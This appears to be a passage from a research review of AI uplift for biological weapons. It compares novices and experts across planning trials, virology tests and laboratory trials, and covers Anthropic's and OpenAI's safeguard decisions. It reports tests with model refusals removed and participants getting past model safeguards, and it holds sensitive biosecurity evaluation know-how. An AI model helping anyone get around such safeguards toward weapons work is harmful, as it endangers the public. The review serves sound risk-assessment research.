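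The example does not fully explain OpenAI's result. The weak model improves novices' chance at each separate step by 0.4 and experts' by 0.1, so a study that graded steps separately would find that novices gained more. OpenAI graded five separate tasks and found the opposite. Its accuracy scores did penalise early mistakes, which makes each task a little like a short chain of steps. But if the expert advantage was real, GPT-4 probably also helped experts more within the tasks, perhaps because they asked better questions and caught more errors.

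The example also treats all novices as equally capable, which makes their unaided chance look too small. If one novice in a thousand were as capable as an expert, the group's average chance would be about 0.0001, almost twenty times the figure in the table. Some novices may well be that capable, at least at writing plans, since RAND's highest-scoring team had no background in biology.

Research on office work has often found the largest gains among less skilled workers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an assistant based on GPT-3. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained 30%, while the most skilled agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their conversations fell a little. *Generative AI in Action* (2026),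 a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top performers. But a support conversation is short, and the customer can usually report quickly whether a suggestion worked. In the invented example, the weak model helps novices more on tasks of up to three steps and experts more on longer ones. The same model could therefore help beginners most in a call centre and experts most in a long biological project.

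### Steps that require practical skill

A strong model might also improve some steps much more than others. Suppose it raises novices' chance of success to 0.97 on each of nine steps, but the tenth requires practical laboratory skill and their chance stays at 0.1. Their overall chance is then 0.076, compared with 0.737 if they had reached 0.97 on all ten. If experts have the skill and keep their 0.98 on every step, they are about eleven times as likely to succeed as novices.

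A written trial would miss most of this difference, because on the other nine steps alone, novices would succeed with probability 0.760 and experts with 0.834. If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, novices with AI should catch up with experts in written trials but not in the laboratory.

This explanation fits a lasting expert advantage better than it fits OpenAI's result, because nobody in that study did any laboratory work. Laboratory experience could still have helped the experts recognise that a plausible instruction would fail in practice. But that is another way of catching a model's errors, and it should matter less as the errors become rarer.

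The size of the barrier also depends on whether people can try again. A novice with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. That would raise the overall chance in the example from 0.076 to about 0.50. However, the novice would have to notice each failure and have enough time and materials to repeat the work. Obtaining materials, which includes passing suppliers' checks on synthetic DNA orders, is a separate barrier that better advice does not remove.

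### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Researchers disagree about how much biological weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) used the history of the American and Soviet programmes to argue that collecting the necessary information and expertise does not guarantee success. She and a colleague interviewed former scientists, technicians and managers from these programmes.

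One of her main examples is a Soviet weapon that a Russian institute designed and a factory in Kazakhstan was supposed to produce. The factory received detailed written instructions and samples but needed five years to make the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. They then spent three more years adapting the process to local equipment, skills and conditions, and the final weapon differed from the original design.

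In an interview for the podcast Hear This Idea, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she also described a new weapons institute that the Soviet Union opened in the 1970s, staffed with leading civilian scientists. They took about five years to learn the work, even with training from people with weapons experience. Former American scientists told her they had needed about two decades. When she asked former weapons scientists whether terrorists could do the same, they at first thought it would be easy. They changed their minds after she asked them to describe each stage, because at every stage they thought of something else the terrorists would have to know.

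A similar pattern appeared in civilian research. In 2002, American virologists built a virus using commercially available materials and equipment, and some policymakers worried that terrorists could copy the experiment from the published paper. Kathleen Vogel reported in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (2013) that the materials were fairly easy to buy, but one of them was hard to prepare. The scientists succeeded only after learning to recognise by sight and other senses when it was ready. People without that skill failed to repeat the experiment, even with the written instructions and free access to the materials.

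These cases are good evidence that written instructions are often not enough, but weaker evidence that experts will keep a large advantage over novices, because most of the people who struggled were professionals. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that expertise with one biological agent transfers poorly to another. A PhD in biology might therefore give someone only part of the skill a particular project needs. If experts in the invented example had a 0.3 probability of completing the practical step instead of 0.98, a strong model would bring their overall chance of success to only 0.25. They would then be about three times as likely as novices to succeed, instead of eleven times.

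Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025) that safety assessments have overestimated this barrier. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their work, they break tacit knowledge into separate abilities and argue that AI models can put guidance on these into words. Since a skill that has been explained in words is no longer tacit, on this view a novice may not need years beside an experienced scientist if a model can explain what to look for and help when something goes wrong.

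Their main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training, but taught himself from online sources and repeatedly solved problems the instructions did not cover. Brent and McKelvey consider his chemical work more complex than the laboratory techniques for working with animal viruses. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a laboratory task with a virus, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance.

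Neither kind of evidence shows that AI removes the barrier. Breivik is one person who succeeded, and we can't tell from his case how many equally determined people failed. He also worked with chemicals, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that living organisms are much less predictable than the materials in other weapons. The conversations with AI models tested the quality of the advice, but no novice tried to follow it in a laboratory. Breivik succeeded without a language model, so if his example does apply to biology, the internet alone may already be enough for some determined beginners, which would make the danger greater but AI's contribution to it smaller.

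In her article on de-skilling, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also responds to the argument that AI can turn tacit knowledge into instructions. She accepts that scientists can put some of their practical knowledge into words, especially when they work side by side. But people may not realize that something they do is essential, so they can't explain it. Teams also develop knowledge that no single member has. The text used to train a model might contain neither kind of knowledge, although the model could still help a novice find another way to do the work.

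Both sides think success takes practice, because even Breivik had to solve problems as they arose. They disagree about whether a novice can learn enough by practising with a model's help or needs an experienced person present. An Anthropic test with eight participants gives weak evidence for Brent and McKelvey's view. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the participants did surprisingly well on basic laboratory tasks, including those who had only the internet. But the tasks were easy, and there was no sign that AI helped.

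### Which group becomes dangerous first

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020), published two years before ChatGPT appeared, uses a chain model to compare the biological risk from the many people with few resources to the risk from the few with great resources. In the model, an attacker must pass every step between intention and a biological event. The chance of passing a step rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, so weak attackers are common and strong ones are rare.

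In this model, a powerful attacker is the more likely cause of an event, even though weak attackers are far more numerous, because each additional step multiplies the powerful attacker's advantage. With fewer steps, weak attackers can quickly become the more likely cause. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits people most, as the single practical step limits novices in the ten-step example.

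The same reasoning suggests that AI will bring experts to a dangerous level before it brings novices there, because experts start closer to that level and have fewer weaknesses for a model to correct. If a 25% chance of completing the ten-step project counted as dangerous, the weak model would take experts past that level while novices remained at 2.8%. A company that tested only novices could therefore miss that its model had already made experts dangerous.

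However, the group that becomes dangerous first may not pose the greater risk later. Without AI, novices in the ten-step example would have to outnumber experts by about 18,000 to one to produce the same number of successes. That ratio falls to 12 to one with the weak model and almost one to one with the strong model. If novices still had only a 0.1 chance of completing the practical step, they would have to outnumber experts by about 11 to one even with the strong model.

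In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimated the sizes of the real groups. He considered a hypothetical future model that would help with planning an attack and enable another 10% of people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) to make a virus in a laboratory. The table gives his estimates of how many people could do the laboratory work, with gains and totals calculated from them.

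| Group | Number of people | Able without AI | Able with AI | Gain | Ratio | Additional people able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2 | 30,000 |
| People with STEM bachelor's degrees | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 10 points | 11 | 2 million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points | 10 | 1.8 million |

The biologists have the largest gain in percentage points but the smallest relative gain, and they make up less than 1% of the additional people who become able to do the work. The figures illustrate how experts could gain the most as individuals while novices accounted for nearly all of the new capability. They are one researcher's judgments about a model that did not exist, so they cannot establish which group actually gains more.

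Few of these people would ever want to cause harm. Righetti also estimated what share of the capable people in each group would try to make a virus in a given year, and his estimate was highest for biologists. Combined with the table, his estimates imply that without AI, biologists would make about half of all attempts by capable people, but with AI they would make only about a tenth. Part of that drop comes from his assumption that AI would double the share of less trained people who try. Without the doubling, biologists would still make only about a sixth of the attempts with AI.

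## 2025: novices with AI on written plans and test questions

If experts gained more from early models because they could catch the models' mistakes, their advantage should have shrunk as models became more reliable. By 2025, models were outscoring specialists on difficult biology tests, and researchers were testing how well novices performed with them. In most of these trials, novices with AI wrote better plans or answered more questions correctly than novices with only the internet. But none of the trials gave novices and experts the same models and tasks, so they can't show which group gained more.

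### Models and virologists on the same test

In April 2025, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well people or models solve problems in practical laboratory work. They developed its 322 questions with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Ho and Berg (2025) explain in their review for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, that many questions include images and that the writers tried to avoid anything a web search could answer. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas.

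The low average partly reflects strict scoring. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. On a question with five statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time gets the whole question right only 22% of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22, if the judgments are independent). Someone who judges each correctly 85% of the time scores 44%, so a moderate improvement in knowledge can double the score.

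According to Anthropic, Claude went from scoring below the virologists to well above them within a year. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024 had already passed them, and by June 2025 OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 43.8%. Newer models did not always score higher. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February. By 2026, models were increasingly helpful beyond test questions, across the broader workflow, including troubleshooting in the laboratory, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*.

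Anthropic called the VCT "saturated" in May 2025 because its models had passed the human average. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since a top score of 43.8% left plenty of room to measure further progress. They considered the VCT more informative than other common biology tests because it covers practical knowledge that textbooks leave out. But they warned that high scores are harder to interpret than low ones, because a model that fails such a test probably adds little risk, while a model that passes might still be of little use to an amateur in a real laboratory.

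### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic also tested whether people could use the models' knowledge in a longer task. Participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had an unrestricted version of Claude. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric that covered the main steps. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI companies and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this type.

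Anthropic ran two trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one with its own employees and one with people recruited through the contractor Sepal. For the Claude 4 models, it recruited groups of 8 to 10 people through Sepal and another contractor, Mercor. The table shows the average scores.

| Model | Participants | Internet only | With Claude | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Outside recruits | 24% | 50% | About 2.1 |
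| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic employees | 27% | 57% | About 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Outside recruits | 25% | 42% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Outside recruits | 25% | 63% | 2.53 |

Claude Sonnet 4 has a lower ratio in the table than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Deloitte revised its rubric between the trials. Under the new rubric, the same Claude 3.7 Sonnet plans gave a ratio of 1.53 instead of 2.1. The ratios on that rubric rise with the models' general abilities, from 1.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Anthropic also noted that the participants had used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the final one.

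Every plan in these trials still contained at least one critical failure, even the one that an Anthropic employee wrote with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 91%. Participants with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical errors than the control group, and Opus 4 raised the average score by 38 points, but no one in any group produced a workable plan. Because of this floor effect, the trial shows that novices made progress but not how close they came to a plan that could succeed.

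Anthropic called the participants novices but did not describe their training in detail. Its employees scored slightly higher than the outside recruits both with and without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the ratio between the two scores was almost the same for both groups. No group consisted of biologists chosen for their expertise, so the trials measured uplift for non-specialists but not how it differs from uplift for experts.

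### The decision to apply stricter safeguards

Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of security measures and misuse protections than it had used for earlier models. Its policy at the time required these measures for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons, a threshold close to the current definition of CB-1. Anthropic applied the measures because its tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, although it had not concluded that the model did.

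Most of the tests were designed to show that a model was clearly below the threshold. For the planning trial, Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, just inside the acceptable range, but the trial was too small to establish that the true ratio was below 2.8. Anthropic gave the average scores as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%. If those margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.7.

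Other tests also influenced the decision. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the models for three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many people. They saw less improvement in Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under its ordinary safeguards.

Anthropic was less worried about experts. A specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days testing whether the models could help experts develop new biological threats, and concluded that Opus 4 was unlikely to help them to a seriously concerning degree. OpenAI's 2024 results had suggested that experts gained more than novices. Anthropic's judgment does not show that this had reversed, because OpenAI's experts worked on known tasks that students also attempted, while Anthropic's specialist considered novel weapons, for which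 even an expert needs a great deal of help.

### The contrast with RAND's result

Anthropic presented its trials as an update to RAND's study, which had found no significant benefit from the models of summer 2023. It argued that models had improved substantially since then and were showing clearer signs of contributing to biological risk.

Better models probably explain part of the difference, but the studies also differed in other ways. RAND's teams used models that often refused to answer, while Anthropic tested its models with refusals removed. RAND also included people with biology experience in its standard teams and gave them seven weeks. Someone with seven weeks may find most of the useful information without AI, while a novice with two days benefits more from a model that finds and organises it quickly.

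The scores on Deloitte's revised rubric are better evidence that stronger models helped more, because participants used unrestricted versions of all three Claude models for similar tasks. Participants using Opus 4 scored 21 points higher than those using Sonnet 4, a difference unlikely to be due to chance even with groups of 8 to 10 people.

### Epoch AI's objections

Ho and Berg's main complaint about the planning trial was that outsiders could not tell what its scores meant. Anthropic did not publish the rubric, so a plan that scored 63% might have been nearly complete or missing its hardest parts. Companies may be justified in withholding a rubric that would reveal dangerous information, but Ho and Berg thought they also left out details that seemed harmless, such as the range of possible scores.

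The upper threshold was especially puzzling because a fivefold uplift over a control group at 25% would require a score of 125%. If the scale stopped at 100%, no model could have reached it. The lower threshold, a ratio of 2.8, was attainable because it required a score of 70%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had also registered a simpler criterion in advance, an average score of 80% among people with the model. That criterion does not depend on the control group's score.

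Ho and Berg also noted that written trials leave out the two obstacles that sceptics consider decisive, which are the need for hands-on tacit knowledge and the need for access to a well-equipped laboratory. Such access is expensive and hard to get without attracting attention. They were unsure how much either obstacle would protect against misuse, partly because many people already have laboratory access, and thought that trials in real laboratories would be needed to find out.

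Despite these criticisms, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying ASL-3. They thought the tests made it plausible that amateurs could make biological weapons with AI, though the tests were not strong evidence of it. They were more concerned about companies that published little or nothing. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini was broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody outside the companies could know how novices would have done with it in Anthropic's trial.

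### OpenAI's High rating for ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI made a similar decision two months after Anthropic. In July 2025, it released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse websites, run code and do multi-step research, and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but took precautions anyway. It gave the same explanation in August when it rated GPT-5's reasoning model High.

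*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an independent commentary, notes that ChatGPT Agent did about as well as the earlier o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities, so the rating did not follow a sudden jump in test results. The commentary also notes that OpenAI argued for the first time that a product was safe because of its safeguards, and not simply because it lacked dangerous abilities. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence.

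Both companies acted when they could no longer be confident that their models were below the threshold, so neither decision was a finding that AI had made novices dangerous.

### A larger planning trial with a different result

Amazon's researchers later ran a much larger trial and found no clear benefit for biology. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Participants in the biology part had taken at least one relevant university-level course but had not completed a biology degree. They were similar to the students in OpenAI's 2024 study, though probably less experienced on average.

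In the biology part, 45 people wrote plans with only the internet, 49 had an AI model from the start, and another 45 wrote plans without the model one day and revised them with it the next. This design separates the effect of AI on writing a new plan from its effect on improving an existing one. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if at least one measure of quality improved in both new and revised plans. Each improvement had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests and cover at least 10% of the measure's scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four areas. The experts still rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biology cases, so access to good advice did not reliably produce better plans.

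The strict standard probably does not explain why the result differs from Anthropic's. If Gupta and colleagues corrected for 30 comparisons, their trial had about an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.7 standard deviations in new plans. Anthropic's participants gained roughly two to three standard deviations with Opus 4, depending on what the published margins mean. Amazon's trial would almost certainly have detected a gain that large.

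The difference more likely comes from the model, the participants or the task. Gupta and colleagues describe their model only as a pre-release frontier model, so their results are hard to compare with those for a particular version of Claude. Their participants also had less time and had to plan for production, delivery and avoiding detection. The trial is good evidence that a capable model does not automatically help novices write better plans, but it does not show that Opus 4's effect was due to chance.

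### Novices on eight sets of biology tasks

The broadest novice study from this period used questions with known answers instead of plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared people who could use several AI models with people who had only the internet. The tasks came from eight sets and were all done on a computer ("in silico"). Besides the VCT, the sets included questions on human pathogens and molecular biology, longer research questions and programming problems. Participants had 90 minutes for most multiple-choice questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

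Participants used the public versions of models available in mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. They could switch between models and compare answers. This is closer to ordinary use than Anthropic's trials were, because people seeking help aren't limited to one company's model. But it also makes it hard to attribute the result to any particular model.

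Zhang and colleagues studied two groups of people they considered biology novices. Ten people from mostly non-scientific fields, such as English, film and psychology, answered the written questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI, so each person served as their own control. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did the coding and long virology tasks. Each usually did only one task, with or without AI.

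Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues summarise the overall result as 4.16 times greater accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Without AI, novices were right about 5% of the time. Multiplying their odds by 4.16 gives

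4.16 × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.219

and converting these odds back into a probability gives 0.219 / 1.219, or about 18%. Novices with AI were therefore right about 3.6 times as often. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%, so the gain is clear but its size is uncertain.

The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the low score without AI. On the VCT, novices without AI scored 5.1%. Someone who marked statements true or false at random would score about 6% on questions with four statements and 3% on questions with five, so these novices scored about as well as they would have by guessing. Two people attempted each of the 60 VCT questions in the study. If one worked with AI and the other without it, the 5.1% represents about three correct answers.

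The difference in points is more reliable. Novices with AI scored 27.7% on the VCT, a gain of 22.6 points. On questions about human pathogens, they scored 41.3%, compared with 10.4% without AI. The largest gap was on a programming task, where people with AI averaged 77.8% and people without it 16.7%. Both groups scored zero on another programming task.

Ten people did the work on six of the eight sets, so these results depend heavily on how representative those ten were. Some participants had tested language models or written prompts for them, which many novices haven't done. But participants had no financial incentive to do well, so they may have been less motivated than someone determined to succeed. Because participants alternated between the two conditions, differences in their ability don't explain the gain, but a different ten people might have benefited more or less.

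### A long task with no gain

AI did not help on the long virology task. People without it scored 58.2% and people with it 53.4%, a difference that chance could easily produce. In this task, unlike the others, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone a published paper that contained much of the necessary information. They suggest that AI had less to add because participants had to read a source rather than find one.

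If that explanation is right, much of the benefit on other tasks may have come from finding and selecting information. Experts often already know where to look, so this help should be worth less to them. But the evidence is weak, because only about 15 people did the task. Some models also refused to help with it, and the instructions accidentally omitted a required section.

Refusals seem to have been less of a problem elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure comes from an automated analysis of what participants wrote, so it would miss anyone who had trouble but did not mention it. The analysis also recorded a model refusal for 22% of participants working without AI, even though they had no model to use, so its results are only rough. Even so, the large gains show that the safeguards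 did not stop the models from being useful on these tests.

### Novices who scored below the models

On many tasks, novices would have done better by copying a model's answer. A model alone scored 49.2% on the molecular biology questions, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills such as reading figures and checking protocols, a model alone scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%.

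The simple formula for unreliable models does not allow for this. It assumes that users keep all of a model's correct answers and fix some of its wrong ones, so a person with a model can never do worse than the model alone. If people also lose a fraction *d* of the correct answers, their chance of being right becomes

*r*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *r*)*c*

where *r* is the model's accuracy and *c* is the chance that a user corrects an error. For the molecular biology questions, *r* is 0.492. Even if novices never corrected an error, they must have lost about 49% of the available correct answers to end up at 25.3%. If they corrected some errors, they lost even more. For LAB-Bench, the minimum loss is about 30%.

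Novices can miss a correct answer by asking a poor question, choosing a weaker model or rejecting good advice. About 83% of participants with AI tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing models. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Novices who check an answer may replace a correct one with a wrong one, although checking is normally sensible.

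Novices also could not tell very well when they had succeeded. When people with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for people without it. If a project had three independent steps and someone had a 45% chance of getting each one right, they would get all three right only about 9% of the time, even if they felt certain about each.

These results also cast doubt on Anthropic's use of Claude alone as a stand-in for an "uplifted novice". Anthropic compared Claude's answers to 33 questions about biological weapons with those of people who had different levels of training. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of the questions, well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. If real novices using a model miss many questions that it answers correctly alone, the model's score will overstate what they can do with it.

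On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, novices with AI instead outscored the best model alone, 27.8% to 21.1%. A few participants found questions from this test online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for it early. Even so, the result is weaker evidence that people improved on the models.

### Novices with AI compared with unaided experts

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the eight sets, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. These included the VCT and the human pathogen questions, on which people with AI but no biology training outscored specialists who had the internet. Experts scored higher on the molecular biology questions, 32.5% to 25.3%.

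However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. The scores of novices without AI barely changed over the session, but novices with AI improved on several sets, and experts might also have done better with more time. On the VCT, the novices led by only 5.5 points, and giving the experts more time could have reduced or reversed that lead.

The experts also had no AI, so the study measured only three of the four groups needed to calculate differential uplift. It lacked a group of experts with AI, which would show how much experts gain. The next table shows the scores experts with AI would have needed to match the novices' uplift on two of the tests.

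| | VCT | Human pathogen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, internet only | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% | 41.3% |
| Experts, internet only | 22.2% | 31.0% |
| Experts with AI | Not tested | Not tested |
| Expert score needed to match the novices' gain in points | 44.8% | 61.9% |
| Expert score needed to match the novices' ratio | 121% | 123% |

The novices were certain to gain more by ratio, because experts could not have matched them even with perfect scores. In percentage points, either group could have gained more on the VCT. Experts would have needed to score 44.8% to match the novices' gain, and o3 alone scored 43.8% on the full test. Experts who copied o3's answers would have nearly matched that gain, and those who also corrected a few of its errors would have exceeded it. On the human pathogen questions, experts would have needed 61.9%, but the models alone averaged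 41.1%, so experts would have had to add a great deal of their own knowledge.

We can't predict those scores from the novices' results. Experts might use more of a model's correct answers than novices do because they recognise good advice, or fewer because they trust their own judgment over the model's. The study shows that novices with AI could outscore unaided specialists on some written tests, but not that AI had closed the gap between novices and experts when both use it. It also did not test whether novices could physically carry out what they wrote, which Hong and colleagues examined in a laboratory.

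### Trained biologists outside their specialty

A small experiment with an earlier model had less favourable results, even though its participants had much more training. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), Esvelt, a biologist at MIT and co-founder of SecureBio, asked 12 people with graduate training in biology to predict what would happen if someone created and released a particular organism. Specialists had analysed this possible biological threat but had not yet made it public, and none of the participants knew about the analysis.

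Ten participants used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search for an hour, and two had only web search. Esvelt had Claude grade their answers against a rubric based on the specialists' report. The group with AI averaged 28.5 out of 100 and the group without it averaged 43.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. A magazine article from 2010 on a related subject scored 36. The control group was too small to show that the model made biologists do worse, but there was no sign that it helped them.

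The model's answers often included the claim that the organism could not grow, and most participants accepted it. Esvelt, who had helped write the specialists' report, then questioned the same model while trying not to reveal the answer. He asked for examples and prompted it to reconsider its claims whether or not they were correct. After 15 minutes, the model's summary of the conversation scored 80. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 5 with similar questioning.

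This is the clearest case from the period of an expert getting much more from a model than other people did, but the relevant expertise was very narrow. Graduate training in biology did not protect participants from a confident mistake outside their specialty. Esvelt knew the correct answer, which helped him keep the conversation on the right subject. He acknowledged that his questions might have contained hints despite his efforts to avoid them. His result comes from one person working on one problem, so it cannot show how much specialists usually gain.

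Esvelt proposed that models pass through four stages for any new threat. First they cannot reason about it, then they can only with the help of an expert who already knows of it, then with other experts, and finally with unskilled users. He thought a new model could skip a stage, but in this scheme experts always benefit before novices or at the same time.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the models that had already outscored virologists on the VCT, yet it misled trained biologists on Esvelt's problem. The VCT covers difficulties that experienced virologists know how to solve, while Esvelt's problem required a conclusion that nearly every specialist had doubted at first. A model can therefore be reliable enough to help novices outperform experts on established laboratory knowledge, but be useful on a new problem only to someone who knows where its reasoning goes wrong.

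## Laboratory trials with novices

The written trials of 2025 could not show whether novices with AI could do the physical laboratory work. Three controlled trials have tested novices in a laboratory: two pilots with eight and ten people, and a larger one with 153. In the larger trial, AI did not increase the share of novices who completed the main sequence of tasks, though people with AI got further on most individual tasks. Only nine of the 153 completed the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with experts.

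### Two pilots

Even the participants without Claude did well in Anthropic's eight-person pilot in 2024, which left little room for the model to improve results. If the two groups were equal in size, a difference on any task would have been statistically significant only if all four people with Claude succeeded and all four without it failed. The pilot therefore provided more evidence about how novices perform unaided than about the effect of AI. Anthropic concluded that tacit knowledge might be less of a bottleneck than many had suggested, and co-sponsored a much larger trial to investigate further.

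*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a second pilot, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had three days to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and the other five could use only the internet. Anyone who failed could try once more.

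| | Internet only | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Final test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The ChatGPT group led on every measure, but never by more than two people. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt lead at least this large about a quarter of the time. With five people in each group, only a lead of four or more would have been statistically significant. Even if ChatGPT tripled the success rate, from 20% to 60%, a trial of this size would detect the effect only about one time in seven.

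Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues thought the task was too easy to reveal uplift, because most of the control group eventually finished it. They recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI.

They also argue that such studies should concentrate on how AI helps or hinders people rather than on statistical significance. In their own early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that a confident mistake like this can waste hours in a laboratory. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the problem, but some participants said its long answers slowed them down. Observations can identify such problems, but only a larger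 trial can show whether AI helps more than it hinders.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Anthropic helped to sponsor. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. Participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Many were therefore novices in lab work but not in biology.

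Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for about the last two weeks, GPT-5. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. They were not necessarily unrestricted, because a model can also refuse requests without a classifier.

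Participants had five tasks. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The next three, the "core" tasks, were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The fifth was measuring an amount of RNA. Together, the tasks model the work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, although participants did not carry the product of one task into the next.

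Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, but they worked alone and could not ask for help online. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

### Results by task

The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded at all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The p-value was 0.759 in a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI.

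The next table combines the paper's ratios with success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account of the trial. A ratio above 1 favours the AI group.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
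| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

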